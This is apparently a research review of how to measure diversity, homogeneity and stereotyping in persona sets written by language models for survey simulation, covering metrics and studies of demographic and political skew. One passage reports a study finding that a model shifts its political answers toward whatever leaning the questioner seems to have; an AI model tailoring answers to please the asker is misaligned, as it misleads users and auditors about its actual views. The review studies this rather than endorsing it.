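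The last column of the table shows why it is risky to judge a set by how often a persona matches an individual. If the profile contains no useful information about the question, a perfect copy of the population matches a randomly chosen person 26% of the time, while the nearly neutral set matches 38% of the time. If every persona gave the most common answer, the rate would rise to 40%. A researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt to get more individual matches could therefore end up with a more uniform set. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the fit to the distribution.

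Individual accuracy also needs a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On questions about US social attitudes, the models were at best as accurate as the table. The table gives everyone with the same demographics an identical answer, so a persona set can match or beat the models' accuracy and still be far too uniform.

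### Too uniform and too divided at once

A set can vary too little and still exaggerate the differences between groups. To see this, split the variance in two:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Among real people, the groups average 2.8 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Among the personas, the groups average 2.2 and 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group.

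| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Variance within groups | 1² = 1.00 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Variance between groups | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Total variance | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Share explained by group | 4% | 88% |

You can predict a persona's answer almost entirely from its group, but a real person's hardly at all. Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the spread within groups, is 0.4 for the people and 5.3 for the personas. According to Xiao and colleagues, real group differences in personality usually fall between 0.1 and 0.5, and psychologists already call a value of 2 "huge".

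The total variance captures little of this. It drops by 30%, which a researcher might report as mild homogeneity. If the standard deviation within each group of personas were 0.63 instead of 0.3, the total variance would be 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.04, the same as in the human data, and group membership would still explain 62% of it.

The invented numbers are plausible. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. They also checked the result with Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't depend on how one numbers the answers.

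Predicting the direction of group differences is much easier than predicting their size. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, but still predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions tested. That may be enough for choosing survey questions, but a study of how much groups disagree would also need the size of the differences.

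The split also depends on which groups the researcher picks. If the personas differ too much by religion but the researcher groups them only by gender, the exaggerated differences count as variation within groups and look like healthy individual variety.

### Answers that belong together

All the measures so far score one question at a time. For example, two policies might each have 50% support in a population, but only 5% of people support both because those who like one usually dislike the other. The correlation between support for the two policies is then −0.8. If 50% of the personas also support each policy, but they decide on each one independently, 25% support both and the correlation is 0. The set gets a perfect alignment score of 1.0 on each question, even though it contains five times as many supporters of both policies as it should.

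Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the correlations between people's answers, using 175 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They averaged each group's answers to each question, calculated how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the groups, and compared these correlations with the human ones. Agreement would be about 0 if there were no real pattern, and it was 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. Phi-3, a small model, scored 0.16 when prompted to answer as a member of each group. A version of phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group scored 0.09, although its answer distributions on single questions were closer to people's for most groups. A researcher who compared only single questions would therefore have judged the fine-tuned model more representative.

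Ten group averages give only a weak estimate of a correlation. Williams and colleagues had to use averages because they sampled every answer separately, so they had no simulated individuals whose answers they could compare across questions. Researchers with a persona set can avoid this problem by having each persona answer the whole questionnaire. The correlations can also be too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which the views of simulated philosophers were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers.

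### The shape of a population

Xiao and colleagues treated each person's and each persona's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire as a point in 44-dimensional space. They asked whether the simulated points fill the same region as the human ones.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than that person's k-th nearest real neighbour, where the researcher chooses k. Naeem, Oh and colleagues introduced the measure in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). They drew the neighbourhoods around the real points because generated data has more outliers, and outliers have very large neighbourhoods.

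Outliers among the real people can still inflate coverage. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 5 on some trait, k is 1, and all of a thousand personas score 3.5. The person at 3.5 is covered, and so are the people at 3 and 5, because each one's nearest real neighbour is at 3.5. Coverage is therefore 60%, even though the personas are all identical.

Coverage also doesn't reflect proportions, since one persona in a neighbourhood counts as much as a hundred. Adding personas can only raise it, so two sets can be compared fairly only if they are the same size. Even a representative sample can score below 1. If a researcher surveyed a fresh sample of the same population, as large as the original, each original respondent's nearest neighbour would be equally likely to come from either sample. Coverage would then be about 0.50 with k = 1 and about 0.97 with k = 5. The human score of 1.00 that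 Xiao and colleagues list comes from comparing the human data with itself.

Next, the Hopkins statistic measures whether the points clump together. The researcher picks some random locations in the box that contains the simulated points and measures the distance u from each location to the nearest point. They also pick the same number of simulated points and measure the distance w from each of those to its nearest neighbour. Then

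H = sum of u / (sum of u + sum of w)

When the points are clumped, most random locations fall in empty space, so u is large, w is small and H approaches 1. Points scattered at random give an H of about 0.5, and points on a regular grid give a lower value.

Wright (2022) warns in *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?* that many researchers get this formula wrong. The correct formula first raises each distance to the power of the number of dimensions. In Wright's example of redwood seedlings in a square plot, three values of u are 0.085, 0.078 and 0.158, and three values of w are 0.028, 0.028 and 0.12. The plot has two dimensions, so the distances should be squared, which gives an H of 0.71. Without squaring, H is 0.65.

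The formula in Xiao and colleagues has no exponent, although their data has 44 dimensions. With an exponent of 44, even slight clumping would push H close to 1, so the simpler version may be more useful in practice, but 0.5 then no longer has its textbook meaning. The shape of the data also affects H. Wright filled a circle evenly with points and got 0.75, because random locations in the surrounding square often landed in the empty corners. Personality data has many empty corners, since few people call themselves both very talkative and very reserved. The sensible benchmark is therefore the value for real people computed in the same way, which was 0.57. Even a good value doesn't show that the personas are in the right place. The box is drawn around the simulated points, so personas that evenly fill a small patch in the middle of the human range would still get a good value.

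High coverage can also hide a lack of real variety. Xiao and colleagues drew an example in which all the simulated points lie along a single winding line, which passes through enough human neighbourhoods to reach a coverage of 0.89. People on a line differ in only one way. To catch this, they estimated the local intrinsic dimension, or roughly how many independent ways there are to differ from one's neighbours. On a line, doubling the distance around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in d dimensions it multiplies them by 2 to the power d. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

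dimension = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ / r_k), taken over the k − 1 nearer neighbours

Five neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an estimated dimension of 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a line. Neighbours at 4.0, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9 and 5.0 give 9.2, because in many dimensions nearly all the neighbours are about equally far away.

The dimension depends only on the ratios of distances, so it stays the same if every distance in the population shrinks to a hundredth of its size. Random noise also has a very high dimension, so a score above the human figure of 14.4 is not by itself a good sign. MiniMax-M2-Her scored 22.3, but its answers came close to only 6% of real people.

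One way to detect noise is to have each persona do the same task several times. Xiao and colleagues collected three self-introductions per persona and calculated an intraclass correlation for features such as length and use of "I":

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

Here W is the variance among one persona's own texts, B is k times the variance of the personas' averages, and k is now the number of texts per persona. If B is 4, W is 1 and k is 3, the ICC is 3/6 = 0.5, so half of the variation comes from the personas and the rest from random sampling. A low value means much of the apparent variety would be there even if every profile were the same.

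### Measures for free text

Profiles and open-ended answers have no numbered options, so researchers count words or compare meanings. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group. They used white people and men as the reference groups because English texts often treat them as the default and leave them unlabelled. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word counts as marked only if it passes this test against both reference groups.

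For each word, the method divides the difference in log odds between the two groups by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and keeps words above 1.96. Suppose "resilience" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about women and 5 times in 10,000 words about men. The method first adds a prior from the other texts in the dataset, say 10 further uses in 10,000 words, to both sides. The counts become 40 and 15, and

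z ≈ ln(40/15) / √(1/40 + 1/15) = 0.98 / 0.30 = 3.2

so "resilience" is a marked word for women. A rare word that appears three times for women and never for men, with a prior of one use, gets only 1.2. The prior keeps the list from filling up with accidents.

Looking for marked words doesn't require anyone to know the stereotypes in advance, whereas a ready-made list misses any stereotype that isn't on it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used only the flattering words from one such list, like "tall" and "athletic". But a marked word isn't necessarily a stereotype, and the number of marked words depends on the amount of text, since ten times as much text in the same proportions would make every z-score about three times as high. The method also can't show how the reference group is stereotyped, because every other group is measured against it.

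Lutz and colleagues measured flattening within a group by semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of texts from that group. Three texts at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from one another have a diversity of 0.2. A thousand texts consisting of 500 copies of each of two originals 0.4 apart also have a diversity of about 0.2, because about half of the pairs are identical. A group reduced to two clichés can therefore look as diverse as one with a range of people. The scores also depend on the embedding model, so they are useful mainly for comparing groups, or personas with people, under the same model.

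Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, designed a test for caricature, where a persona talks about its identity instead of the subject. One of their examples has GPT-4 write forum comments about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person. The test needs three sets of texts, with 100 in each:

- a nonbinary person on computers
- a "person" on computers, with no identity given
- a nonbinary person with no topic given

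The individuation test checks whether a classifier can tell the nonbinary person's comments on computers from the unspecified person's. The classifier trains on 80% of the texts and tries to sort the rest. An accuracy of 50% means that the two are indistinguishable, so there is no caricature to measure.

If they aren't, the exaggeration test shows what the difference consists of. Cheng and colleagues found the words that distinguish the texts with no topic from those with no identity, and used their embeddings to draw an axis running from "computers" to "nonbinary". They then measured the average similarity of each set of texts to this axis:

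exaggeration = (target − no identity) / (no topic − no identity)

If the similarity is −0.10 for the texts with no identity, 0.20 for those with no topic and 0.14 for the comments under test, exaggeration is (0.14 + 0.10) / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments about computers have the same similarity as texts written with no identity, and a score of 1 means that they have the same similarity as texts written with no topic.

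Individuation was of little use in interviews, where every persona averaged above 95%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the interview answers varying less than the forum comments, which makes them easier to tell apart. High individuation can therefore reflect homogeneity as well as difference.

The exaggeration measure can miss a stereotype that is already part of how the model portrays a group. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, some of the comments were about how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona had a low caricature score. The measure can also label an accurate simulation as exaggerated, because it doesn't use any human writing. For example, if real nonbinary people do bring up their identity more than others when discussing health, a simulation that reproduced this would score as exaggerated, and only a comparison with their actual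 writing could reveal the error.

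## Whose traits are overrepresented in the profiles that language models write?

Some of the skew in a persona set comes from its sources, such as the Wikipedia biographies in MatrAIx, and some from the model that writes the profiles. When researchers ask a model to invent people without giving it a population to match, it mostly writes about young professionals in big American cities who are liberal or moderate. The studies disagree a lot about other traits. The same model can write a population with almost no gay people for one prompt and an almost entirely gay population for another.

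### Adding detail to census records

Li, Chen and colleagues ran the largest study of how a persona set changes as a model adds detail to the profiles. They used six open models to write about a million personas at four levels of detail. The first level has only census traits. The model adds more facts about the person at the second level, adds subjective traits as well at the third, and writes a life story at the fourth. The personas then voted in simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections and answered 500 questions from OpinionQA. In the simulated 2024 election, every state went Democratic.

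The more the model had written, the further left the results moved. Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, was an exception and leaned right.

The formula for silicon samples needs one more term to show where the error could come in. Let B be the census traits, D the details that the writing model adds, and V the vote. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B, D) · P(D | B) · P(B), summed over all B and D.

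The census supplies the distribution of demographic traits, P(B), the writing model adds other details to each persona, P(D | B), and the answering model predicts the persona's vote from both, P(V | B, D). Suppose that half of the people in a demographic group are active in their community, and that 70% of those vote Democratic, compared with 40% of the rest, so the group's Democratic share is 55%. If the writing model makes 95% of the group's personas active in their community, the share rises to 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 68.5%, even if the answering model is exactly right about how each kind of person votes.

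Li, Chen and colleagues found that the text of the profiles became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more of it. The life stories were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community" and contained little about hardship.

But the answering model could produce the same result by itself. The profiles might describe the right number of personas as active in their community, and the answering model might predict a Democratic vote whenever a profile mentions volunteering. Comparing the four levels of detail can't separate these explanations, because it only shows that the added text affects the vote. It helps to have one model answer for personas that several others wrote from the same census traits, because any difference in the vote beyond chance must then come from the profiles. This comparison still can't show which writing model is right, and if they are all biased in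 the same direction, the runs will give similar results that are all wrong.

Only the votes and the poll answers can be checked against known correct values. No survey has collected life stories from a representative sample of Americans, and real people may also sound cheerful when they describe themselves. So the word analysis shows that the profiles became more positive, but not how much too positive they are.

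Election results are also imperfect benchmarks. About a third of eligible Americans didn't vote in 2024, so a persona set that matched the adult population exactly could still differ from the result. The models' training data may also have included the 2016 and 2020 results. The 2024 election is a better test, at least for Llama 3.1, whose training data ended in December 2023.

Detail can still help. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) cites a study in which detailed descriptions of a person's values worked much better than short labels at getting models to give politically unexpected answers.

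### Profiles that state their politics

A more direct test is to have the writing model state the person's politics in the profile, so no answering model is needed. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+. They gave each model a person's gender, race or generation, either stated directly or implied by a name such as Jose, and asked for a profile that included politics, religion, sexual orientation, class and occupation.

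Of the 500 profiles that GPT-4o mini wrote for men's names, 499 were of liberals, as were all 500 for women's names. Claude and Llama also made more than 90% of each sex liberal. Command R+ was less extreme, making 25% of the men and 4% of the women conservative. At least some of the liberal lean is therefore already in the profiles before anyone asks the personas a question.

Age was the main exception. When the prompt called the person a Baby Boomer, Llama made 100% of the profiles conservative, Claude 90% and Command R+ 78%, while GPT-4o mini still made 82% liberal. A set from Llama, Claude or Command R+ could therefore have a believable share of conservatives overall, with nearly all of them over 60.

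It isn't clear how well these results carry over to current models. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study in which 76% of 43 models preferred the Democrat in the 2024 race, and a 2025 test in which every frontier model scored left of centre. However, both concern the models' own answers rather than the profiles they write, and those answers depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the distance between Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and those of real Democrats rose from 0.26 to 0.68 when the prompt suggested a right-leaning questioner. The newest models in the studies of profiles discussed here date from 2025. Anyone who uses a newer model should spend an afternoon counting the liberals in its profiles rather than guess.

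### Personas based on a personality test

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave the models no demographic information. Each model received 24 yes-or-no answers to a personality questionnaire and had to imagine the person who gave them, including their age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. Amidei and colleagues ran each of five models ten times on all 826 sets of answers. The table gives the average percentages.

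| Writing model | Women | Non-binary | White | Conservative | Progressive | Christian | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 29 | 99 | 0 | 35 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 3 | 62 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 65 | 76 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 0 | 99 | 43 | 37 | 61 | 0 |

Most of the remaining personas from the GPT and Claude models were political centrists and agnostics. None of the five models wrote any Muslim or Jewish personas. The average age was between 28 and 32, and most of the personas lived in large US cities. The percentages usually changed by only a point or two between runs, so generating more personas would not have fixed the skew.

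It's harder to say what the percentages should have been. The questionnaire answers came from GPT-4o playing students modelled on a Spanish sample that was 79% women and about 19 years old on average. Claude's 88% women is closer to that sample than GPT-4o's 26%, and the youth of the personas might partly reflect the answers. The answers also describe improbably virtuous people, who averaged 5.9 out of 6 on questions such as whether they had ever cheated at a game. But even without a reference population, at least one model must be far off, because one wrote only men from the 826 sets of answers and another wrote 91% women.

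Of the five models, GPT-4o wrote the highest share of LGBTQ+ personas, at 29.9%. Nearly all of these were non-binary or had another gender outside male and female, a group that made up 29.5% of all its personas. It seems to have written hardly any gay or bisexual men and women.

These results are very different from those of Wang and colleagues, even for the same models. Llama 3.1 70B made 81% of the women bisexual and 80% of the men gay when it received only a name, but it made 99.98% of the personas straight when it received questionnaire answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that models overproduce sexual minorities because online text mentions people's orientation more often when they aren't straight. This may contribute, but it doesn't explain why the results were nearly opposite, since both studies asked for the person's orientation. The share of gay personas seems to depend heavily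 on the prompt.

The religion that models assign also depends on small choices in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues used names to signal that a person was white, all four models described 72% to 82% of the people as Jewish. When the prompt simply called the person white, GPT-4o mini described all 50 as Christian.

### High psychoticism and non-binary personas

Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaire answers to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude. The LGBTQ+ share rose to 94% and 99%, respectively. The other three models showed little such increase, with Llama 3.1 70B reaching 3% and Llama 3.2 3B staying at zero. Conservative personas disappeared in all five models.

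Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism with being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models are treating these identities as a disorder. A milder explanation is that the models may be reacting to the unconventional opinions in the questions rather than to anything about aggression. A person with the top score prefers to go their own way rather than follow rules, and thinks that marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with.

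Either way, this is a problem for anyone who builds personas this way. Suppose a safety researcher wants to test a chatbot on antisocial users and asks Claude to write personas from high psychoticism scores. Nearly all of the personas will be non-binary, so the test can't separate the effect of the users' behaviour from the effect of their gender.

Raising everyone's neuroticism had a smaller effect. It increased the share of progressives with all five models, from 9% to 21% in Claude's case.

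### One gender per occupation

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, compared model-written profiles with real workers, using 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of people in 41 US occupations. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except for DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. Every request was separate, so a model couldn't see what it had already written and balance it.

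DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender, and Gemini 89%. This can happen even if a model's estimate of the real proportions is fairly accurate. If 85% of engineers are men, "man" is the best guess for any one engineer, but a model that makes the best guess 10,000 times writes 10,000 men. The same thing could explain some of the results in which nearly all profiles were liberal.

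In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model gave most workers the gender that is in the minority in reality. In 20 of those 27, that gender was female. About 23% of real chefs are women, but women were the majority of chefs from all four models. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality.

To summarize the pattern, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the share of women in the profiles from the real share x:

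log-odds of a woman in the profile = α + β · (x − m)

Here m is the real share of women in the median occupation, about 36%. α shows whether the models write too many or too few women in that occupation, and β shows how quickly the share of women in the profiles changes as the real share changes. Across all the models, α was −0.85 and β was 13.26. The curve therefore predicts that women will make up about 5% of the profiles in an occupation that is 20% women, and about 91% in one that is 60% women.

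Whether women are overrepresented depends on the measure and the model. The average share of women over all the occupations is slightly too high, but on the curve for all the models combined, the share is 6 percentage points too low in the median occupation. On separate curves for each model, it is 7 to 11 points too high for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, and 8 points too low for Gemini.

### Too few white workers, or too many?

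The same study found that white workers were underrepresented in the profiles by 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. This seems to contradict the nearly all-white populations in Amidei and colleagues, but their prompts gave only a personality, while the prompts in this study named an occupation in the United States.

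Some of the shortfall of white workers comes from how race and ethnicity are counted. The Bureau records Hispanic origin separately from race, so many Hispanic workers also count as white, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their personas. The four gaps add up to −11 points, whereas they would add up to zero if both sets of figures totaled 100%. If the missing labels are mostly "white" labels for Hispanic workers, this difference in counting accounts for about 11 of the 31 points. Many of the people with two labels are probably Hispanic workers whom the Bureau also counts as white, though van der Linden and colleagues interpret the missing double labels as the erasure of mixed-race people.

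Double counting can't explain the lack of Black workers in the profiles. They hold about 11% of the jobs in the median occupation, but the fitted curve gives them about 0.3% of the profiles. Some other gaps are just as extreme. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and the Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 percentage points too high.

Gemini's profiles were, on average, almost as racially varied within an occupation as real workers, and much more varied than the other models' profiles. But Gemini also underrepresented white workers the most, by 44 percentage points in the median occupation.

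All of these figures come from one wording of the prompt, so asking for "a random engineer" might give a different mix.

### Personas written as a list

In *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Repeating the same prompt gave them nearly identical personas, so they asked for lists of 30 short descriptions and had the model expand each one.

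This set was more varied than the ones above in some ways. It had 201 different occupations, and the most common ones (graphic designer, estate agent and accountant) appeared only 12 times each. Of the 150 personas whose gender the prompt didn't specify, 75 were women. Random draws would produce an even split only about once in 15 tries, so GPT-4 may have been balancing its lists, which it couldn't do in the occupation study because the requests were separate. An even split may also be inaccurate, since addictions can be more common in one sex.

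The personas were 37 years old on average and ranged from 17 to 67, but only one of the 450 was 65 or older. About 86% seemed to be American, although the prompt didn't mention a country. That figure is rough, because Salminen and colleagues used a tool that guesses a person's country from their name, and many American names are also common in Britain or Australia. The researchers had no data on real people with these addictions to compare the personas with.

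Five public health professionals rated how stereotypical 30 of the personas were, and the average was 3 out of 7. This is reassuring about the individual profiles, but it is weak evidence about the set as a whole. A 35-year-old American accountant with a gambling problem is not a stereotype, and a reader who judges one persona at a time won't notice that almost none of them are old.

Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Personas*, repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and found that the profiles used a wide vocabulary, regardless of the persona's age, gender or country. But they measured the variety of words within each profile, for example by dividing the number of different words by the total, so the scores would be just as good if all 450 profiles were identical.

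### The skews side by side

| Trait | Direction of skew | Models | Reference population | Where the results disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Too many liberals, too few conservatives | Six open models (Li, Chen and colleagues); four models (Wang and colleagues) | US election results and polls; US population figures | Yi-34B leaned right. Three of four models made most Baby Boomers conservative. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 43% conservatives from questionnaire answers. |
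| Age | Mostly young or middle-aged adults | GPT-4 (Salminen and colleagues); five models (Amidei and colleagues) | None | Average of 37 in one study, 28 to 32 in the other |
| Country | Mostly the United States | Same as for age | None | Little disagreement, but one study guessed the country from names |
| Gender | Usually one gender per occupation | Four models (van der Linden and colleagues) | US workers, 2023 | Women range from 0% to 91% in Amidei and colleagues. GPT-4 split lists evenly in Salminen and colleagues. |
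| Race | Too few white and Black workers, too many Hispanic and Asian workers | Four models (van der Linden and colleagues) | US workers, 2023 | Four of five models wrote 89% to 100% white people in Amidei and colleagues, which has no reference population. |
| Sexual orientation | Far too many gay and bisexual people | Four models (Wang and colleagues) | US population figures | Four of five models wrote at least 97% straight people in Amidei and colleagues. |
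| Religion | Mostly Christian or unaffiliated | Four models (Wang and colleagues) | US population figures | Names meant to signal white people produced mostly Jewish personas. The GPT and Claude models in Amidei and colleagues wrote mostly agnostics. |
| Occupation | Many designers, teachers, social workers and engineers | Four models (Wang and colleagues) | None | GPT-4 wrote 201 different occupations in Salminen and colleagues. |

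## Do personas from minority groups turn into stereotypes?

A persona set can include the right number of Black or non-binary people and still portray them as stereotypes. When a prompt names someone's race or gender and asks for a self-description, language models write about that identity much more than real people do, especially for minorities. Stereotyping is harder to judge in answers to opinion surveys, because groups do differ in their opinions.

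### Why flattering words can still stereotype

The marked-word method comes from a 2023 study in which Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 personas, 90 per model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. They used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The marked words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Middle Eastern personas mentioned headscarves and religion. Non-binary personas used words about being non-binary, such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations".

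None of the top words was negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, the personas' average sentiment was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can still stereotype a group. "Strength" and "resilience" were typical of the personas of Black women, and if everyone expects Black women to be strong, the hardship that requires strength starts to look normal. The researchers cite work linking this image to psychological distress and poor health. Praise can also imply that the quality is unusual in the group. For example, in GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a marked word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people.

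Stereotyped personas also make chatbot tests less useful. If nearly all the Black women in a set are proud and resilient, testers learn little about how the chatbot treats a Black woman who is bored, petty, or having an ordinary day.

Cheng and colleagues compared the Black and white personas with texts from an earlier study, in which Black and white Americans described themselves and imagined being of another race. The models used more words from a list of known stereotypes than the people did. But the list measured stereotyping poorly, because GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of the words stereotypically associated with Black people than its Black personas did. The most stereotyped human texts came from people imagining that they were Black, and a language model told to be a Black woman is in much the same position.

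### Answering like an outsider

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models answer more like members of a group speaking for themselves or like outsiders imitating a member. They recruited 3,200 people and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) for each of 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

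The researchers use "misportrayal" to describe a model's answers being closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to group members' own answers. They expected this because online text rarely identifies its author, and when a text mentions that someone is blind, the writer may well be sighted. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

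The researchers measured similarity in six ways for each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per question for each group. When asked what it is like to be such a person in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The effect didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

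So misportrayal isn't limited to minorities, and on the first question it was worst for white people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that white people rarely mention their own race, which leaves others to write about it. The effect is also less solid than it looks from the counts, because the six measures all use the same answers and so are not independent tests. And for many identities, the members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly, so being closer to one than the other may not mean much.

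The evidence for flattening, the loss of differences within a group, was more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Non-binary personas, for example, kept saying that people ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained using both "he/him" and "they/them". The models flattened nearly every group, including white men. The researchers argue that flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike, which doesn't mean that the models flatten those groups more.

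The researchers' third concern is essentializing, or treating an identity as a fixed essence that determines what a person is like. GPT-4 greeted a friend with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when playing a Black woman and with "Hey buddy" when playing a white man. Here the researchers blame the prompt as well as the model, because specifying only a person's race and gender already treats those as the things that matter.

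They tried a partial remedy for each problem:

- **Names.** Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not always. It did less for white personas, and no name tells a model that someone is blind.
- **More randomness.** Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, didn't restore human variety. By 1.4, GPT-4 was writing nonsense, and only its count of unusual words had reached the human level.
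- **Other kinds of persona.** A researcher who only wants varied answers doesn't need race or gender. The invented characters from Persona-Chat, one of whom has a cat named George, gave the widest range of answers on three of the four models. Some of that range came from the models repeating details like the cat.

### What people say about themselves

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025) compared generated personas with real people's descriptions of themselves. They asked 126 Americans six questions on topics such as their values, skills and average day. Then they gave each person's details to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 in four versions, ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas (126 people × 4 versions × 3 models).

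One participant, a Black engineering manager in her early fifties, described herself as a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate and spends too much time in doctors' offices. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and about often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. That could also be true of her, but she didn't mention it in her own description.

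Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked for overused words in two ways. They searched for terms that were common in one group's texts and rare in the others, and for marked words, with white people as the reference group. They labelled the results by hand as racial, cultural or about adversity. The table lists some of the marked words, leaving out those that only name the group, since the prompts named it too. The last two columns show how varied the texts were when the prompt gave only a race.

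| Group | Marked words in personas | Marked words in people's own descriptions | Variety, personas | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | hiking, honesty, town, midwest | husband, southern, house, children | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, roots | technical, science, god, design | 1.19 | 1.97 |
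| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, anime, games | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | helping, business, festival, morals | 1.10 | 1.91 |

The researchers labelled the words using their own judgement, but few people would dispute "kimchi" or "abuela". The same models also wrote the white personas, whose marked words are much more ordinary. This helps answer a better objection, that chatbots write more elaborately than survey respondents whatever the subject.

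The variety scores are the best evidence in these studies that models reduce variety more among minorities than among white people, because every group's prompts contained the same amount of information and the real people were about equally varied in every group. The order of the groups is more reliable than the exact scores. The published formula is an average distance that can't go much above 1 for this many texts, so the scores must be on a different scale. Giving the models more details increased variety only slightly. Across all groups, the personas scored between 1.62 and 1.71 depending on the prompt, compared with 1.91 for real people.

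### What names and interviews change

Lutz and colleagues compared nine prompt formats. They had five open models, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompts conveyed the identity by a label ("a Hispanic woman"), by categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Each prompt also told the model to be this person, told it to think of this person, or continued an interview in which the person had already answered questions about their identity.

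Non-binary personas had the least varied self-descriptions and the most marked words, and men did best on both measures. Among the racial groups, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas fared worst. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas weren't, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

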